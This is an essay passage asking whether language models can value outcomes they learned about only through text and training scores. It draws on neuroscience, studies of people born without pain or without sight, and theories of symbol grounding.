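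The brainstem can detect a scuttling shape, but it has no concept of a spider and can't understand the sentence "There's a spider behind you." Yet many people would tense up on hearing it. Byrnes explains this with a "short-term predictor," a small circuit that learns to predict a built-in reaction just before it occurs. When a real spider scuttles past, the brainstem produces a reaction, such as a racing heart, and the predictor strengthens its links with whatever the person is thinking about then. Later, a sentence that brings spiders to mind is enough to activate the predictor, which can set off the reaction by itself.

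The predictor also has to avoid learning the wrong links. Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appears shouldn't become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, which pushes out the daydream before the predictor learns anything.

Repetition also helps, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule shows. Suppose a person meets spiders in five different places, the reaction has a strength of 1 each time, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the predictor sums its links with everything the person is attending to, its link with "spider" grows from 0.1 after the first meeting to about 0.41 after the fifth, while its link with any one place never exceeds 0.1.

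In a later discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes applies this to a spider that jumps out from an exercise bike. One such fright might become linked to exercise bikes too weakly for the person to notice, and the link would fade after they saw enough harmless bikes. He adds that seeing a real spider usually produces a stronger reaction than expecting one.

Some findings in animals fit this account. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which makes sense if evolution built many specific reactions into these areas. But the article calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes is confident about the predictors but much less sure about the social instincts he builds from them. It is also unclear what the theory implies for the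 experiment by Atlas and colleagues, in which the amygdala kept responding according to past shocks after people were told that two faces had swapped roles. Byrnes places many of the predictors in or near the amygdala, but a predictor that responds to thoughts might or might not respond to the thought of the swap.

If Byrnes is right, the first premise is close to the truth but too narrow. An outcome can already matter to a person before she has experienced it, since her brainstem can react to a scuttling shape even if no spider has ever bitten her. What matters to her can also be something other than the harm that the words describe. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive to win the approval of those whose reactions feel important to them. When a father says "That's wrong", his daughter may care because she wants him to think well of her, even if she doesn't know what is wrong with the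 act.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain, so researchers can test whether someone needs to have felt pain to judge how bad it is. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger and colleagues, 2006) compared such patients with other people. The patients rated the pain in situations described in words much as the others did, and they recognised pain in faces about as readily.

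The researchers then showed video clips of injuries without any visible or audible reaction from the victim. On average, the patients rated these injuries as less painful and found the clips less upsetting, though their pain ratings varied more. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but this link did not appear in the comparison group.

The patients had probably learned from other people which events hurt and what a person in pain looks like. This would help them judge pain from a description or a grimace. With a silent clip, they had to judge it from the injury itself, which most people can do by drawing on memories of similar injuries.

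Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned such patients in a 2009 study. *Walking a fine line* reports that the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded to other people's pain in both the patients and the comparison group. But according to the British Psychological Society, these responses went together with bodily arousal only in the comparison group. In the patients, empathy scores were related to activity in brain areas that help people take someone else's perspective.

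The patients may therefore have reached a similar evaluation by thinking about the victim's situation. *Pain suffering and the self* similarly holds that thinking about other people's pain can distress someone who has never felt such pain. *The Anatomy of Suffering* instead emphasises that these patients' responses to other people's pain are blunted. The scans can't settle the matter because, as *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out, the insula and cingulate cortex may respond to anything important, not only to pain.

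That study instead used hypnosis to make ordinary people less sensitive to pain, which weakened their brain responses to other people's pain. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, researchers used a fake painkilling gel to make 45 people's right hands less sensitive. They predicted that the participants would feel less empathy for injuries to other people's right hands, but empathy did not fall. So it is still uncertain how much people use their own sense of pain when they judge someone else's.

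Byrnes's theory of compassion offers one explanation of the patients' results. He thinks a predictor learns to recognise a person's own displeasure, then responds briefly when she sees signs of displeasure in someone else. If she regards that person as a friend, this feels bad to her. Someone who has never felt pain has still felt other kinds of displeasure, so a grimace could activate the predictor. A silent injury provides fewer cues. But Byrnes did not design the theory to explain these experiments, and the patients could also have learned what a grimace means without this mechanism.

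The patients' other feelings also limit the comparison with language models. The patients don't feel pain, but they can presumably still feel grief, disgust or embarrassment and use these to imagine how bad pain might be. Their results show that a person can judge a particular outcome without having felt it, but not that someone with no feelings at all could do the same.

### Knowing about colour without seeing it

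Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has found that people born blind understand a great deal about colour, although the philosopher John Locke argued that they could not truly understand it. According to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), blind people understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour.

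Blind people might learn only verbal associations, such as "banana" with "yellow". To test this, Yazzolino, Aheimer, Bedny and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the colours of natural and manufactured things. The researchers expected blind people to learn mainly what helps explain why things have their colours.

Experiments with invented objects support this. The science writer Emma Barratt reports that blind people could work out what to expect of a new object's colour from its category alone, much as sighted people did. They can't have memorised the answers, because the objects were invented. Barratt adds that blind people almost certainly acquired this understanding through language.

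Blind people also do well on other questions about appearance. Inverse describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues in which 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, and grouped them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did equally well in most cases. Landau and Gleitman (1985) described a girl blind from birth, Kelli, who used words such as "look", "see" and "green" at about the same age as sighted children.

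These results are good evidence that people can learn through language how something works without ever having perceived it. But the studies tested knowledge and reasoning, not valuing. A blind woman may know why sunsets are red and that people travel to see them, but we can't infer from this whether a description of one gives her any pleasure. On Paul's view, she also can't learn from such facts what seeing a sunset is like.

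The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A listener must already have something for words to act on, but she doesn't need to have experienced the outcome they describe. Similarly, the mice that had never felt a shock still froze when a neighbour received one.

### Training scores in place of outcomes

The second premise is broadly true of language models, but something similar is true of people. A newborn cares only about what evolution has made her care about, and much of what matters to her later comes from her parents and friends. We don't usually conclude that her values belong to somebody else. The premise supports the conclusion only if text and training scores are the wrong kind of source, so that nothing a model got from them could matter to it.

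Preference training is the most obvious substitute for outcomes, since a high score works much like a reward. The score reflects only how well an answer matches human judgements, but animals can also learn from a signal that rewards matching others. Asterisk describes how young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Some dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the remembered song, even though the young bird gets no food for a good note.

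A reward model usually gives an answer one overall score, while Byrnes thinks the human brain may have hundreds or thousands of separate signals for things such as goosebumps, crying and fleeing. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. With a single score, a dangerous answer and a rude one can get the same low score, although developers can reduce this problem by using several scores.

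The signals also come from different places. In Byrnes's account, the brain checks its predictions against the person's own built-in reactions, whereas training checks a reward model's predictions against other people's judgments. If those people all believe that butter is good for burns, the model will never have a burn of its own that could correct the error.

A person's reactions also keep correcting her throughout life. Asterisk notes that current AI systems can't learn fully continuously, because their knowledge is fixed after training. If a user tells a model that its advice made a burn worse, the model can change its answer in that conversation, but the next user may get the old advice.

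Some newer systems learn more directly from what happens in the world. In a 2026 article on their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, body positions, movements and task success. If such a robot drops a cup, it has failed at a physical task and not just at describing one. The failure affects the model only through a training signal, but a burn also affects a person's brain only through signals from the skin. So the fact that a model learns about an outcome through a signal doesn't by itself show that the outcome doesn't matter to it.

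### Whether a model's words are about the world

A model can't think that burns are bad if its word "burn" doesn't refer to burns. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for earlier AI systems by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads to more symbols, and nothing connects them to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models can escape this difficulty. They think an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have favoured it because that information was useful.

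Text can satisfy the first condition, because people write about a world they have seen and touched. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because their words connect to it through other people. A language model is one step further removed, because its words connect to uranium through what people have written.

The second condition matters because a representation must be able to be wrong. Predicting the next word isn't usually enough, since a model can correctly predict a false sentence. But later training often rewards true answers, which favours internal states that help the model get the facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that instructions and examples in a conversation can temporarily set a standard of correctness.

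On their account, a model needs neither a body nor sensory data. They imagine devices that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. This model would know far more about how experiences fit together than a text model does, but it would still be predicting recordings of other people's lives. Similarly, connecting a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's words refer to if the robot's successes and failures play no part in the model's training.

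Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that theories of this kind were convincing because they explained animals that had to find food and escape danger. Cojocariu argues that training a model to produce suitable language is different, and that the model gets its connection with the world from the people who rate its answers. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack the kinds of attitude this requires.

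The uranium example is a good answer to part of Cojocariu's objection, since people also rely on others for many of their connections with the world. It works less well for evaluations. A laboratory could show that raters were mistaken about uranium, but when they reward a model for calling an act wrong, there may be nothing to check their verdict against except more human judgements. So even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about "uranium", training may teach a model to use "wrong" for whatever its raters condemn. This is the best support the grounding debate gives to the claim that models only report human values. But a child also learns the word "wrong" largely from what adults condemn, and can later use it to criticise them.

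Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand language or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Reference is necessary for valuing, but not enough. If a model's words refer to burns, its statement that burns are bad can be about burns. That doesn't mean the model cares about them, just as someone can know the price of uranium without caring whether it rises.

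### Valuing as a function or as a feeling

On a functional view, a value is a state that ranks possible outcomes and guides what the learner does, including in new situations and when nobody asks for an opinion. Byrnes's theory fits this view well. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he suggests that programmers could give an AI an innate drive to predict stock prices correctly, though no animal has ever had one.

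By this standard, some language models already have values to a degree. Training on documents has changed their choices, even in situations the documents did not describe. But irrelevant stories can also change a model's moral choices, which suggests that some of its values are weak or unstable. Still, a model that refuses to advertise fake medicine does more than report what people condemn.

The functional view may seem to count too many things as valuing, because a thermostat also acts to keep a room at 20 degrees. Its defenders can reply that a thermostat has one fixed response to one measurement, while a person who values warmth can buy a coat, close a window or move somewhere warmer. This reply makes valuing a matter of degree and doesn't specify clearly where it begins.

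On a feeling-based view, none of this is enough, because something must feel good or bad to the learner. Cojocariu comes close to this view when he describes an organism's connection with the world as "concern-laden", so that it encounters food and danger as things that matter to it. Such concern seems to be missing when a machine outputs the sentence "Burns are terrible" but has nothing at stake.

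The feeling-based view has to explain why patients who can't feel pain still judge it to be bad. It can do so if other feelings, such as sympathy, take the place of remembered pain. For language models, this view makes the conclusion depend on whether they feel anything, which neither premise addresses. Asking them won't settle this, since a model trained on millions of descriptions of feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Cojocariu similarly argues that no test within language can distinguish grounding from sufficiently good mastery of words.

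So the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. If valuing is a function, models can have values that came from people, as children do. If valuing requires feeling, the argument needs the further premise that models feel nothing. Many people would accept that premise, but learning from text doesn't prove it.

Which view to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to let a model manage an email account needs to know how its evaluations affect what it does. Judging whether people can harm the model requires knowing whether it feels anything.

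### Reliability in unfamiliar cases

Even on the functional view, how a learner acquired a value may affect how well it works in a new situation. The patients who couldn't feel pain had the most difficulty judging how much an injury hurt when they had no words or facial expression to go on. A language model may have similar difficulty with harms that people seldom describe. The models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested did worst on questions about how pleasant an experience was. This fits the prediction, but there could be other reasons for it.

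In the table, "measured" marks what experiments or the system's design show directly, and "inferred" marks conclusions from other evidence. The last column gives predictions, not results.

| | People who are told | People who watch | Language models | Prediction for unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | Someone's words (measured) | Someone's distress and its apparent cause (measured) | Text, then training scores (measured) | Models repeat mistakes that their texts and judges share. Observers can notice a harm nobody has mentioned. |
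| Prior acquaintance with the outcome | Usually a sample shock (measured) | Sometimes none of that shock, but other pains (inferred) | No felt outcome that anyone has shown (inferred) | Models misjudge how bad a harm is when people have rarely described it. |
| Correction by later experience | Yes, but often slow (measured) | Yes, but often slow (measured) | Little that lasts after training ends (measured) | A model's mistake recurs until developers correct it. People can correct theirs, unless they avoid the thing altogether. |
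| Bodily response | Sweating and stronger startle (measured) | Sweating (measured) | No known equivalent (inferred) | People may hesitate before they can say what is wrong. A model needs signs of danger in its input. |
| Effect on action | Changes choices and avoidance (measured) | Changes choices, even at a cost (measured) | Changes choices and simulated actions (measured) | All three can act on outdated lessons. A model's stated judgement may also be a poor guide to what it does in a new role. |
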